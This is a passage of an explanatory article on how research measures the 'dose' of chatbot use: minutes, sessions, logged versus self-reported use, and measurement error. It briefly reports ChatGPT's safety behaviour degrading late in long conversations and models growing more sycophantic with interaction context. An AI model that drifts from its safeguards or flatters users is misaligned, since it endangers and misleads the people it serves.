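# How studies measure people's exposure to AI, and what they show about dose and duration

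## What does a "dose" of AI use mean?

Researchers study how using chatbots such as ChatGPT affects people's loneliness, their performance at work and their attachment to the software. Some observe people for a single session, some run trials lasting weeks, and others survey people who have used chatbots for years. In this research, *exposure* means contact with an AI system that a study treats as a possible cause of some outcome. *Dose* means the amount of exposure, measured in a stated unit such as minutes, sessions or messages.

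The word "dose" comes from medicine, where it usually means the weight of a drug. Outside medicine it has no settled meaning. *Variation in the operationalisation of dose in implementation of health promotion interventions* (Rowbotham, Conte and Hawe, 2019) reviewed 130 articles on programmes such as school lessons and media campaigns. Some authors counted what staff delivered, others counted what people took part in, and a few also included how well staff delivered the programme. Researchers who study AI use face the same choices.

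### Minutes, sessions and years

The simplest definition of a dose is the total exposure over a period, called the *cumulative dose*. Fialho, Yiend and colleagues (2025), in *Dose-response relationship in digital psychological therapies for people with psychosis*, split a course of therapy into the length of each contact, the frequency of contact and the number of weeks. Multiplying the three gives the cumulative dose. Fifty minutes of therapy twice a week for ten weeks is 50 × 2 × 10 = 1,000 minutes. Someone who talks to a chatbot for five minutes a day over four weeks has a cumulative dose of 5 × 7 × 4 = 140 minutes.

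*Tenure* is how long a person has been a user, regardless of how much they use AI each day. For example, someone who opened an account three years ago and used it for five minutes a day would have accumulated about 91 hours of use. Someone who signed up a month ago and used it for two hours a day would have accumulated 60 hours. The first person's tenure is 36 times as long as the second's, but their cumulative dose is only about 1.5 times as large.

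The distinction has mattered in at least one study. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, and the difference between the groups was larger among people with older accounts but did not vary with daily minutes of use. However, participants reported both account age and daily minutes themselves, and everyone used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the comparison includes no light users. Account age may also reflect other traits of people who sign up early.

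Measuring use in minutes leaves out what people used the AI for. An hour of debugging code counts the same as an hour of talking through a divorce. Intensity can also vary. Five minutes with a chatbot that flatters its user is a stronger exposure to flattery than five minutes with a curt one. Reliance is separate from both time and intensity. It is how much a person adopts the system's output or hands it work they could have done themselves, and it can be low even in a heavy user.

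### One long session or 28 short ones

A person who spends 140 minutes with a chatbot in a single sitting has the same cumulative dose as someone who spends five minutes a day with it for 28 days. For some causes, the cumulative dose would be enough to predict the effect. The chemist Fritz Haber proposed in the early 1900s that concentration multiplied by time determines the harm a poisonous gas does (C × t = k), so that breathing half the concentration for twice as long has the same effect. Haber acknowledged exceptions, and the rule breaks down for substances that the body clears efficiently.

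A hypothetical example shows how the same breakdown could happen with chatbots. Suppose each minute of use adds one point to some effect, and half of the accumulated points fade each night. The first person reaches 140 points in the single long sitting but has practically none left by day 28. The daily user gains five points a day and keeps half of the previous day's total, so they never pass 10 points but still have almost 10 on day 28. A researcher who measures on the first day would find 28 times as much effect in the first person, while one who measures on day 28 would find an effect only in the daily user. If nothing faded, both people would end at 140 points. If the effect required an hour of unbroken conversation to begin, the daily user would never show it.

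Evidence from outside AI research suggests that spacing can matter. Mawson and Kang (2025), in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, pooled 22 reports of classroom studies that compared studying over several days with studying in one block. Students who spread out their study remembered 0.54 standard deviations more. A standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of scores in a group, and it lets researchers compare effects on outcomes with different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, this gain puts the average student in the spaced group above roughly 70% of the other group. But the advantage depends on returning to the same material, which a person who asks a chatbot about something new every day isn't doing.

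Frequency may only change how soon an effect appears. In *Cost-effectiveness of twice-weekly versus once-weekly sessions*, Bosmans, Bruijniks and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 200 Dutch patients with depression to therapy once or twice a week, with at most 20 sessions either way. The twice-weekly patients were doing better at six months, but over twelve months the groups did not differ significantly. The twice-weekly patients attended 16.5 sessions on average and the others 14.7, so the doses were not quite equal.

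Chatbots present a further complication because they can behave differently late in a long conversation. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. The chatbot might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A person who only has five-minute conversations is less likely to encounter this problem.

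### What people actually receive

The amount of AI exposure that researchers prescribe often differs from the amount people get. The *assigned dose* is the amount the study design prescribes, the *delivered dose* is the amount the system presents, and the *received dose* is the amount the person attends to.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, close to the requested minimum, but individual averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes. People given the same instruction therefore used ChatGPT for anywhere from about 28 minutes to nearly 13 hours in total over the four weeks.

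Time spent using a program doesn't show how much attention a person paid to it. *Web-Based Self-Management Programs for Bipolar Disorder* gives the example of a participant who has the programme's page open while chatting on Facebook. Similarly, a chatbot user may read only two lines of an 800-word answer. Many studies are unclear about even more basic measures of exposure. *The Measurement of Dose and Response for Smoking Behavior Change Interventions*, a review that separates intended from "enacted" dose, found that 12 of the 19 studies it covered left the frequency of exposure unclear.

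Meyer, Betz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Usage Time*, also consider what happens after a person pays attention. Writing about therapeutic apps, they distinguish time on the platform, how well the person works with the material, whether they learn a skill, and whether they use that skill in ordinary life. Usage time measures only the first of these. Three of the four authors work at GAIA, a digital-therapeutics company, which has an interest in arguing that patients who stop early may have benefited anyway. The distinction still seems right. If a chatbot persuades someone of a false belief, most of the consequences come after the conversation has ended, so usage time doesn't measure them.

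### The shapes a dose-response curve can take

In a *dose-response relationship*, the size of an effect changes with the dose, though not necessarily in a straight line. The invented figures below show how many points of harm different amounts of daily use might cause, and what a user should conclude from them.

| Shape | 0 min | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 120 min | Advice to a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
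| Straight line | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Every minute less helps by the same amount |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | Stay under half an hour; cutting further gains nothing |
| Ceiling | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | Going from two hours to one is pointless; only very light use helps |
| Inverted U | 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | Cutting from two hours to half an hour makes things worse |

The advice reverses when the effect is a benefit. If the benefit appears only above a threshold, very short use is a waste of time. If it has a ceiling, a person can stop once the gains level off. If it follows an inverted U, the best amount lies somewhere in the middle.

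Psychotherapy researchers have argued about the ceiling for decades, and their argument applies almost unchanged to AI use. *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions* (Payne, Stringer and colleagues, 2025) describes two rival models. The older, from 1986, treats each session as a unit of dose, with each one adding less benefit than the one before. The "good enough level" model, from 1996, starts from the fact that patients leave therapy when they feel well enough, so quick improvers attend few sessions and slow improvers attend many.

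In a hypothetical example, patients who improve quickly gain four points a session and leave after five sessions, while those who improve slowly gain one point a session and leave after 20. Both groups gain 20 points in total, so anyone who plots improvement against sessions attended will see a flat line. They could conclude that sessions 6 to 20 do nothing, even though the slow improvers gained a point in each one.

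### Does the dose cause the outcome?

In that example the response determines the dose. This is called *reverse causation*, meaning that the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, even after allowing for how lonely they were at the start. More use may have made them lonelier, or growing loneliness may have led them to use the chatbot more. A third possibility is *confounding*, in which some other factor causes both. For example, a bereavement halfway through the month could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

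*Randomisation* means assigning exposures by chance. Because a coin toss is unrelated to anyone's loneliness or bereavements, the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference larger than chance would produce points to the exposure as the cause. This reasoning applies only to exposures that were randomly assigned. In this trial, researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to a kind of topic, but participants chose how many minutes to spend beyond the minimum, so the finding about heavy users remains open to both alternative explanations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of severe selection bias when researchers compare people who chose to use AI with people who did not.

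Even in a randomised trial, some people ignore their assignment. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the difference between the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not people complied. If half of those offered a chatbot use it and improve by four points, and nobody else changes, the intention-to-treat effect is two points. That is the right number for deciding whether to offer the chatbot, but not for deciding whether to use it, because it includes people who never opened it.

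### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Comparing AI use to a drug fails in some ways, but the comparison can accommodate curved relationships between use and outcomes. As Meyer and colleagues point out, pharmacologists routinely allow for thresholds, ceilings and differences between patients, and they distinguish the dose a patient swallows from the dose that acts on the body.

Unlike a tablet, a chatbot may change during a trial. In the nutrition trial behind *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), the researchers replaced the model with a retrained version in time for the fifth week. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes an unannounced change. On six days in September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the company Anthropic, wrote comments about 16% longer than usual and scored proposed reforms lower. On a day in the middle of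 that stretch, its comments returned to their usual length. The company probably served a different model or configuration under the same name, and an ordinary user could have noticed only by asking the model about itself. Researchers can guard against this by "pinning" one version for the whole trial, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends, but participants then use a more stable product than the public does.

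Users also choose their own dose, for reasons connected with the outcome. Similarly, Payne and colleagues note that in drug trials with flexible doses, the patients who need more of the drug tend to improve less, which makes high doses look worse than they are. Heavy use of an app can be a sign of distress. *Engagement of Users in Digital Health Applications* notes that longer use can also mean the software is hard to operate.

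The most serious problem is that what people receive from an AI depends on what they type. Psychotherapy researchers faced a similar problem long before chatbots. Stiles and colleagues, quoted in *Time Dependency of Psychotherapeutic Exchanges*, criticised the "drug metaphor", in which a therapist supplies active ingredients and more of an ingredient should produce a better result. But if a therapist gives the most reassurance to the patients in the worst state, reassurance will be correlated with poor outcomes even if it helped.

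A chatbot also adapts to its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that a user's earlier interactions often make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user and flatter them. This evidence is about the models' answers, not their effects on the people reading them. But it means that, unlike the contents of a tablet, what people receive from the same model in the same number of minutes can differ from person to person and change with past use.

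### One word for several quantities

"Dose" may mean any of these quantities. Fang and colleagues measure the amount of use in minutes per day. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) uses "dose" to mean how strongly the researchers made a model seek a relationship with its user, and "exposure" to mean repeated sessions. Rowbotham and colleagues found the term "population dose" used for the number of people reached multiplied by the effect on each, a definition that includes the result in the dose.

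"Dose" means different things in different studies, which can mislead a reader who compares headline findings. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment to the chatbot peaked at a moderate dose, but the dose was how warm the model was, and all participants had the same schedule of short conversations. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, emotional dependence rose with daily use. The two results don't conflict, because the first is not evidence that an hour a day is worse than three.

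## How is the amount of use measured, and how accurate are the measures?

Fang and colleagues used the times of people's messages to estimate that participants in their trial averaged 5.32 minutes of use a day. Another reasonable method could have given a very different number. Many other studies have no record of messages, so researchers ask people how much they use AI, and the answers agree only loosely with what people did. Both problems matter for research on dose, because researchers who misidentify the heavy users will probably also misjudge the effects of heavy use.

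### Asking people

The simplest measure is a frequency scale, with answers such as "weekly", "daily" or "several times a day". *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) asked 500 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, how often they used ChatGPT. About 63% used it at least weekly and 32% at least daily. "Daily" covers both a person who asks for one recipe each evening and a programmer who uses a chatbot throughout the workday. The steps on the scale are also unequal. Going from weekly to daily use means seven times as many days, while going from daily to several times a day might only triple the number of conversations. An analyst who codes the answers as 1, 2 and 3 and fits a straight line assumes that the two steps are equal.

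Time estimates are more informative, but they rely more on memory. For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) asked people how many ChatGPT sessions they had in the last seven days and how long a session usually lasted. People answered in bands, so someone who ticked 3–5 sessions and 15–30 minutes could have used ChatGPT for anywhere from 45 to 150 minutes that week. The top bands have no upper limit, so the researcher has to assume a value for the heaviest users. People also have to decide what a session is. Someone who leaves ChatGPT open all day and types into it eleven times could reasonably count that as one session or eleven.

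Experience sampling avoids long recall. Researchers send alerts to people's phones at random moments and ask what they are doing right then. This works well for activities that fill much of the day, but a lot of chatbot use is brief. Suppose participants get six alerts a day for two weeks, 84 in total, spread over 16 waking hours. If someone uses a chatbot five minutes a day, each alert has a 5 in 960 chance of arriving during use, and there is about a 65% chance that none of them will. Someone who uses it two hours a day would report it about ten times. Researchers can instead ask whether people have used AI since the last alert, which picks up more of the brief use but requires them to remember the past few hours. The alerts may also remind people about the chatbot.

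### Turning messages into minutes

*Logged use* is use recorded by software, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. AI companies hold logs for every account. ChatGPT users can also download their own history and give it to researchers, a practice known as data donation. However, a chat history contains messages and times, not minutes of use. Voncken's method shows how a researcher gets from one to the other:

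1. Put the messages of each conversation in order, and pair each question with its reply.
2. Count each conversation as one session.
3. If more than 30 minutes pass between one exchange and the next, start a new session. This limit is the *inactivity cut-off*.
4. Measure each session from its first question to its last reply.
5. Divide the number of sessions by the number of weeks that the history covers.

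The choice of cut-off can matter a great deal. The invented log below shows one person's evening, all in a single conversation.

| Time | Message | Time since previous message |
|---|---|---|
| 19:00:00 | Question | – |
| 19:00:20 | Reply | 20 s |
| 19:04:20 | Question | 4 min |
| 19:04:40 | Reply | 20 s |
| 19:24:40 | Question | 20 min |
| 19:25:00 | Reply | 20 s |
| 20:10:00 | Question | 45 min |
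| 20:10:20 | Reply | 20 s |
| 20:10:50 | Question | 30 s |
| 20:11:10 | Reply | 20 s |

With a 30-minute cut-off, the evening contains two sessions, which last 25 minutes and 1 minute 10 seconds, for a total of 26 minutes 10 seconds. With a 10-minute cut-off, it contains three sessions with a total of 6 minutes 10 seconds. The difference is the 20-minute gap before 19:24:40, which is counted as use only with the longer cut-off. The log doesn't show whether the person spent that gap working through a long reply, which would make the larger total more accurate, or cooking dinner, which would make the smaller one more accurate.

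Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter rule in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. For the 28-day trial that they ran with Fang and colleagues, they counted the actual time between two messages if the second came within one minute of the first, and 15 seconds otherwise. In the invented log, the six short gaps add up to 130 seconds. The three long gaps and the final message add 15 seconds each, for a total of 3 minutes 10 seconds, about an eighth of the total with the 30-minute cut-off.

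The researchers used this rule because some participants spoke to ChatGPT and others typed, and they wanted one measure for both. They could have added up the lengths of the audio clips for speech, but typed conversations have none. When they checked the rule against the true length of the spoken conversations, its estimates broadly tracked how long people talked but tended to be too low.

The rule is probably less accurate for text than for voice. Suppose one person spends 50 seconds on each of ten replies before typing again, and another spends 70 seconds on each. The rule records 500 seconds for the first person and only 150 for the second, who spent longer. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can miss time people spend composing long typed questions. This could distort comparisons between text and voice at equal recorded duration, because a typist with five recorded minutes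 may have spent longer with the chatbot than a speaker with the same recorded time.

Smaller choices in the calculation can also make a less frequent user look more active than a more frequent one. Voncken calculated the number of sessions on a typical day as the median across days. He included days without any use, but dropped unbroken runs of more than five such days so that holidays wouldn't dominate the result. Someone who opens ChatGPT once every Sunday has six empty days between uses, so all of those days are dropped and their median is one session. Someone who opens it once every third day keeps their empty days, so their median is zero.

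Measured use also depends on the period of observation. Sehgal and colleagues counted a person as observed only between their first and last visible ChatGPT messages, because a lack of messages outside that period might mean missing data rather than no use. This is sensible for their purpose, but with a daily rate calculated this way, someone who used ChatGPT heavily in January and then stopped would count as a heavy user, even if they donated their history in December.

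### What the records leave out

Browser tracking covers many AI services at once. Emily McKinley of the University of California, Davis, and her colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public, more than 14 million website visits in total. Dolan (2025) reports in *Most people rarely use AI* that AI sites made up 1% of the students' visits on average and 0.44% of the public's. But the study could include only Chrome users and had no data from mobile apps, so someone who uses ChatGPT only on their phone would look like a non-user. Visits are also a poor guide to time, since an hour-long conversation may involve one visit while ten minutes of shopping involves thirty.

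Logs from a single platform can include use on every device, but only of one product. Of the 408 people whose ChatGPT histories Sehgal and colleagues analysed, 312 (76.5%) also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers had no logs from those services. If one of these people switches from ChatGPT to Claude, their ChatGPT log looks like that of someone who has quit AI. A person's log also misses use on a second account, such as one for work, and any conversations they deleted before exporting their history. If a family shares one account, the log counts everyone's use as one person's.

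Use of AI inside other products is even harder to measure. A person may read an AI summary above their search results and accept an AI rewrite of an email without opening a chatbot. Chat logs don't record this use, and surveys may miss it too because people don't always recognise these features as AI.

Timestamps alone can also overstate exposure. To measure how often people used ChatGPT to answer paid studies, Sehgal and colleagues matched chat histories with records of 712,930 study submissions. In 12,564 cases, the person messaged ChatGPT while working on the study. But when the researchers used a language model to classify the conversations, ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in only 7,100 of those cases. In the rest, for example, the person asked about something else or got no usable answer. Relying on timing alone would have overestimated this kind of AI help by 77%.

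AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, make "minutes of use" ambiguous. Suppose a programmer spends a minute describing a task at 9:00 and an agent works on it until 15:00, posting an update every 54 seconds. The programmer spends two minutes typing a correction at 11:00 and ten minutes reading the result. The one-minute rule gives about six hours of use if it is applied to all the messages, but 30 seconds if it is applied only to those the programmer typed. The programmer paid attention for 13 minutes. Those 13 minutes are probably the relevant dose for a study of mood or attachment, but the six hours of work that the programmer didn't do may matter more for a study of whether programmers lose their skills.

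### Who hands over their conversations

Most people decline to donate their chats. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 237 of them (21%) shared their chat histories. In Voncken's study, 93 people started the survey, 51 reached the donation page and 24 uploaded a file. Sehgal and colleagues drew on an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 eligible people (27%) donated.

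Studies that ask people to share less data can get somewhat higher participation. For *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a tool that labels a person's messages and gives them a file of the labels and times, without the text, which they could inspect before deciding whether to share it. Only 52 of the 139 eligible people (37%) completed the study, which also required them to request their data and come back at least a day later. Some of the rest may have objected to sharing, and others may have forgotten.

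Researchers can also require participants to donate their chat histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) did this with 300 people, who obtained their histories through their right of access under European data protection law. Every participant then has a log, but people who object to donating never join, so selection still occurs, but at recruitment.

People who donate their chats differ from those who don't. In the Character.AI study, donors had been users for longer, disclosed more about themselves to chatbots and were more often single. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their results using a statistical model of who donates. The adjustment depends on that model being right, which is difficult to check.

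The study by Sehgal and colleagues allowed an unusual check for selection. They asked the 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories for a second set of records, from Prolific. The 425 who agreed had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, and the 342 who didn't had 0.259. This suggests that heavy use made little difference to whether people agreed to the second request. It is much weaker evidence about the first request, because nobody has logs for the 2,117 eligible people who never donated.

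Selection can make use and well-being appear related when they are not. Suppose heavy users donate their chats whatever their mood, while light users donate only when they feel well. Among the donors, heavy users will be less happy on average than light users, even if AI use has no effect on anyone's mood.

AI companies don't need donated data to count messages, but they still have to choose whom to study. Phang and colleagues defined "power users" as people who ranked among a day's top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode by number of messages, and followed them from that day on. Someone who qualifies on an unusually busy day will probably use the feature less afterwards, which could look like declining interest. OpenAI also had to rely on volunteers for anything its logs don't contain. It received 4,076 survey responses through a pop-up, but could compare answers with conversations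 for only about 400 people, partly because it restricted that analysis to power users who wrote mostly in English.

### How well do people's answers match the records?

Researchers were studying the accuracy of self-reported phone and social media use long before chatbots. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry et al., 2021) found an average correlation of 0.38 between the amount of use people reported and the amount in their logs, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect linear relationship. Scores on questionnaires about "problematic" use correlated even more weakly with logged use, at 0.25, so a high score on a phone addiction scale is weak evidence that someone spends a lot of time on their phone.

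The result for AI is similar. Among the 455 members of the public in McKinley and colleagues' study, the correlation between self-reported AI use and use recorded in the browsing history was 0.329. Some of the disagreement must come from gaps in the browsing history rather than from people's memories. Someone who mostly uses ChatGPT on their phone could report their use perfectly and still appear to have exaggerated it.

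Voncken compared the survey answers of 24 people with the logs of 24 donors. Sessions per day and minutes per session were about the same in both, but the survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions per week. To protect privacy, he didn't link anyone's answers to their own log, so the comparison shows that the answers were plausible for the group as a whole, but not whether any individual's answer was right. If half the people reported double their true use and the other half reported half of it, the medians could still match. Without that link, the large differences he found are also hard to interpret. The share of people whose typical prompt was a paragraph long was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the logs, where one-sentence prompts were more common. People may forget their short questions, or the two small groups may have used ChatGPT differently.

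Cheng and colleagues compared people's answers with their own chat histories, but on the kind of use rather than the amount. They asked 52 people which roles they most often gave AI in personal matters, such as making a decision for them or editing a message they had drafted. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent role. With eight roles to choose from, random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. The language model that labelled the messages may have caused some of the errors, since it agreed with each human annotator on only about three-quarters of a test sample. But people tended to underestimate how often they asked AI to tell them what to think or do, and to overestimate how often they asked it to help them work things out.

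People may forget such requests or prefer not to admit to them. Ling and Imas (2025), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, argue that *social desirability*, the wish to give answers that make a good impression, leads people to understate their use. They found that university students reported much more AI use among their peers than for themselves. This suggests underreporting, but students could also be overestimating their peers' use.

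A *list experiment* estimates how common an embarrassing behaviour is without revealing any individual's answer. Researchers show some people a list of harmless statements and others the same list plus the sensitive one, and ask only how many are true. If the average count is 1.20 with the short list and 1.34 with the long one, about 14% of people have done the sensitive thing. Sehgal and colleagues used this method to estimate how many people on Prolific had ever used AI to help with a study. The estimate was 14.2%, compared with 11.3% when they asked directly. The difference was not statistically significant, so people don't seem to have hidden much AI use out of embarrassment.

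However, both figures look low compared with the chat histories. Among the donors, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, 68.4% had used it on a study at least once. If weekly users in the general survey were like the donors, about 43% of all respondents (0.634 × 0.684) should have answered yes. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the average donor had about 1,750 submissions on record, and even a few classification errors could wrongly mark someone as having used it on a study. Still, a list experiment can only help people admit to what they remember, and someone who pasted a single question into ChatGPT two years ago may have forgotten it.

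### What measurement error does to an estimated effect

In the simplest case, errors in measuring use make the effect of use look smaller than it is. Let T be a person's true use, and suppose their outcome is Y = a + bT + U, where b is the effect of one more unit of use and U is the effect of everything else, assumed to be unrelated to use. The researcher sees only the measure M = T + E. The error E is *classical* if it averages zero and is unrelated to both T and U.

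When the researcher fits a straight line through M and Y, its slope is the covariance of M and Y (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of M (how much it varies by itself). Because the error is unrelated to anything else, the covariance is b × var(T). This gives:

observed slope = b × var(T) / var(M)

The squared correlation between M and T is cov(M,T)² / (var(M) × var(T)). With classical error, cov(M,T) is equal to var(T), so the squared correlation simplifies to var(T) / var(M), the same fraction as above. If r is the correlation between the measure and the truth, then:

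observed slope = b × r²

This shrinkage is called *attenuation*. With a correlation of 0.33, the estimated slope is 0.33² ≈ 0.11, or 11%, of the true slope. If each extra hour a day really raised a loneliness score by one point, the study would find an increase of about a tenth of a point. This happens because many of the people who report the most use have overestimated it, and their loneliness reflects their lower true use.

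The correlation between use and the outcome shrinks less, to r times its true value rather than r² times. A true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.10, and a study needs roughly nine times as many people to detect a correlation a third as large. A small survey that finds no relationship between reported AI use and loneliness is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

The figure of 11% assumes that browsing histories measure AI use without error, which they don't. If self-reports and browsing histories each contain independent classical errors, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with true use. If browsing histories correlate at only 0.6 with people's total AI use, because they miss use on phones, then self-reports would correlate with total use at 0.329 / 0.6 ≈ 0.55. A study that relied on self-reports would then find about 30% of the true slope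 instead of 11%, which is still severe attenuation.

Measurement errors also blur the shape of a dose-response curve. Suppose use causes no harm below an hour a day and ten points on a harm scale above it. If a quarter of the people who report less than an hour really use more, and a quarter of those who report more really use less, the two groups will average 2.5 and 7.5 points. The difference between them is half its true size, and light use seems to do some harm. If errors are more common near the one-hour mark, a plot with finer categories would show a gradual rise instead of a sudden jump.

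Errors often aren't classical, and they can then make an effect look larger. If everyone reports exactly half their true use, the reports correlate perfectly with the truth, but the slope doubles because two true hours are reported as one. More generally, if reported use rises by k hours for every true hour, plus random error, the observed slope is b × r² / k, where b is the true slope and r is the correlation between reported and true use. With a correlation of 0.8 and k = 0.5, the observed slope is 28% too large. This could happen if heavy users lose track of time and understate their use while light users overstate theirs. At a correlation of 0.33, k would have to be below 0.11 for the slope to be too large, so when reports are that noisy, this kind of compression alone is unlikely to exaggerate an effect.

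Errors that depend on the outcome are more serious, because they can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose everyone uses a chatbot for 30 minutes a day, but people who feel low also feel guilty about their use and report an hour. Reported use will be strongly associated with low mood, even though everyone's actual use was the same. Logs would remove this particular error because they don't rely on people's own reports.

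Some questionnaires about use also ask about the outcome being studied. Zhang and colleagues measured the intensity of chatbot use with a scale adapted from one written for Facebook. The original asks about both time spent and emotional attachment, such as whether people feel out of touch when they haven't logged on. If scores on this kind of scale correlate with emotional dependence, part of the correlation may exist only because both questionnaires ask about attachment.

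Researchers can reduce these problems by asking everyone about their use, collecting logs from some of them, and using that smaller group to estimate how self-reports relate to logs. They can then correct the results for everyone else. But this only works if the people who share their logs misreport their use in the same way as those who refuse.

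## Does an hour of one kind of use equal an hour of another?

Even an accurate count of hours doesn't show what people did in them. If two kinds of use, such as practising Spanish and chatting for company, have opposite effects, a study that adds their hours together can find no effect.

### How opposite effects cancel

In this invented example, everyone would score 20 on a loneliness scale if they used no AI. Each weekly hour of language practice lowers the score by one point, and each weekly hour of companionship chat raises it by one.

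| Person | Practice (hours) | Companionship (hours) | Total (hours) | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Ben | 0 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Chloe | 8 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Dev | 0 | 8 | 8 | 28 |

The average score is 20 at four hours and 20 at eight. A researcher who knows only the total hours would conclude that doubling AI use makes no difference. The only clue that different kinds of use have different effects is that scores range more widely among the heavier users, from 12 to 28, than among the lighter ones, from 16 to 24. A wider range can have other causes, but researchers can easily check for it.

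Whether the effects cancel depends on who is in the sample. Let S be hours of practice, C hours of companionship and T their total, and let b₁ and b₂ be the effects of one hour of each. If other causes of loneliness are unrelated to use, then:

slope for total hours = w × b₁ + (1 − w) × b₂, where w = cov(S,T) / var(T)

The weight w is the share of the variation in total hours that comes from practice. In the table it is 0.5, so the slope is zero. At a language school it might be 0.9, which gives a slope of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8. Among users of a companion app it might be 0.1, which gives a slope of +0.8. Two careful studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about "AI use" even though each activity has the same effect in both samples. Randomisation doesn't solve this if researchers only tell people to use a chatbot more, because the result still depends on how people choose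 to spend the extra hours.

### Frequency and purpose among Chinese students

Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Frequency*, compared the frequency of AI use with its purpose in a survey of 3,283 university students, most of them in Guangxi, China. Students reported how often they used AI tools for study or work, on a five-step scale from "never" to "almost every day", and ticked every purpose they used AI for from a list of eight. A ten-item questionnaire measured their depressive symptoms over the previous week on a scale from 0 to 30. The average score was 8.9.

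Frequency had almost no relationship with depressive symptoms. After adjustment for gender, family background, year of study and institution, students one standard deviation (SD) higher in frequency scored 0.016 SD lower on depression (standardised beta = −0.016, standard error = 0.020). One step up the frequency scale went with a difference of about 0.1 points in depression score. The data are compatible with a small relationship in either direction, but not with a large linear one.

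With all eight purposes in the model, some were associated with fewer symptoms and others with more. The last column below converts each beta into the approximate difference in symptoms between students who ticked a purpose and otherwise similar students who didn't.

| Purpose | Students who ticked it | Beta | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information search | 87.0% | −0.089 | −1.3 |
| Translation | 61.0% | −0.058 | −0.6 |
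| Creative generation | 44.4% | −0.048 | −0.5 |
| Data analysis | 38.0% | −0.033 (not significant) | −0.3 |
| Summarising documents or videos | 27.9% | −0.029 (not significant) | −0.3 |
| Chat or companionship | 19.3% | 0.039 | +0.5 |
| Programming or debugging | 17.4% | 0.057 | +0.7 |
| Writing assistance | 65.6% | 0.060 | +0.6 |

These gaps are small. Adding the eight purposes raised the share of variation in symptoms that the model explained from 3.8% to 5.9%. Testing eight purposes also makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. After a strict correction for this, information search, translation and writing assistance would still be significant, but companionship would not.

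The survey doesn't show that hours of different uses offset each other. A tick for translation counts the same whether a student once translated a menu or translates all day. The frequency question covered only study and work, so a student who talked to a chatbot every night for company but never used one for coursework should have answered "never". Most students were near the top of the scale, with an average of 4.27 out of 5, so the data show little about differences among daily users.

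Cao and colleagues suggest a different kind of cancellation, in which frequent AI use is linked to depressive symptoms in opposing ways. Students who used AI more often rated themselves as more competent with it (beta 0.204) and more AI-literate, for example better able to judge its accuracy (0.069). They also agreed more with the statement "When I cannot use AI, I feel anxious" (0.151). Students who rated their competence and literacy higher had fewer depressive symptoms, while those who reported more of this anxiety had more. The estimated paths from frequency to symptoms were −0.017 through competence, −0.008 through literacy and +0.037 through anxiety. The total, 0.013, was not significantly different from zero.

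The results for life satisfaction were only partly similar. Frequency again showed no significant relationship in the basic model (−0.030). Translation was associated with higher satisfaction (0.055), while writing assistance (−0.056) and companionship (−0.038) were associated with lower satisfaction. The total across the three paths was small and positive (0.020), and this time it was significant.

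Students answered all the questions at one point in time, so their symptoms may have led to their AI use. A student who can't concentrate may ask AI for help with an essay. The anxiety result, the largest in the study, could also appear even if AI had no effect, because an anxious person may both agree that they feel anxious without AI and report more depressive symptoms. Background could matter too, since students from families with more money and connections felt more competent with AI. Feeling competent was associated with fewer symptoms mainly among students low in "psychological capital", a combined score for confidence, hope, resilience and optimism.

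### How a language model sorts conversations

Cao and colleagues had students report their own purposes. In a trial, researchers can assign the topic instead, as Fang and colleagues did. AI companies use language models to sort millions of existing conversations.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by researchers at OpenAI and two universities, sorted messages from about 1.1 million conversations in five steps:

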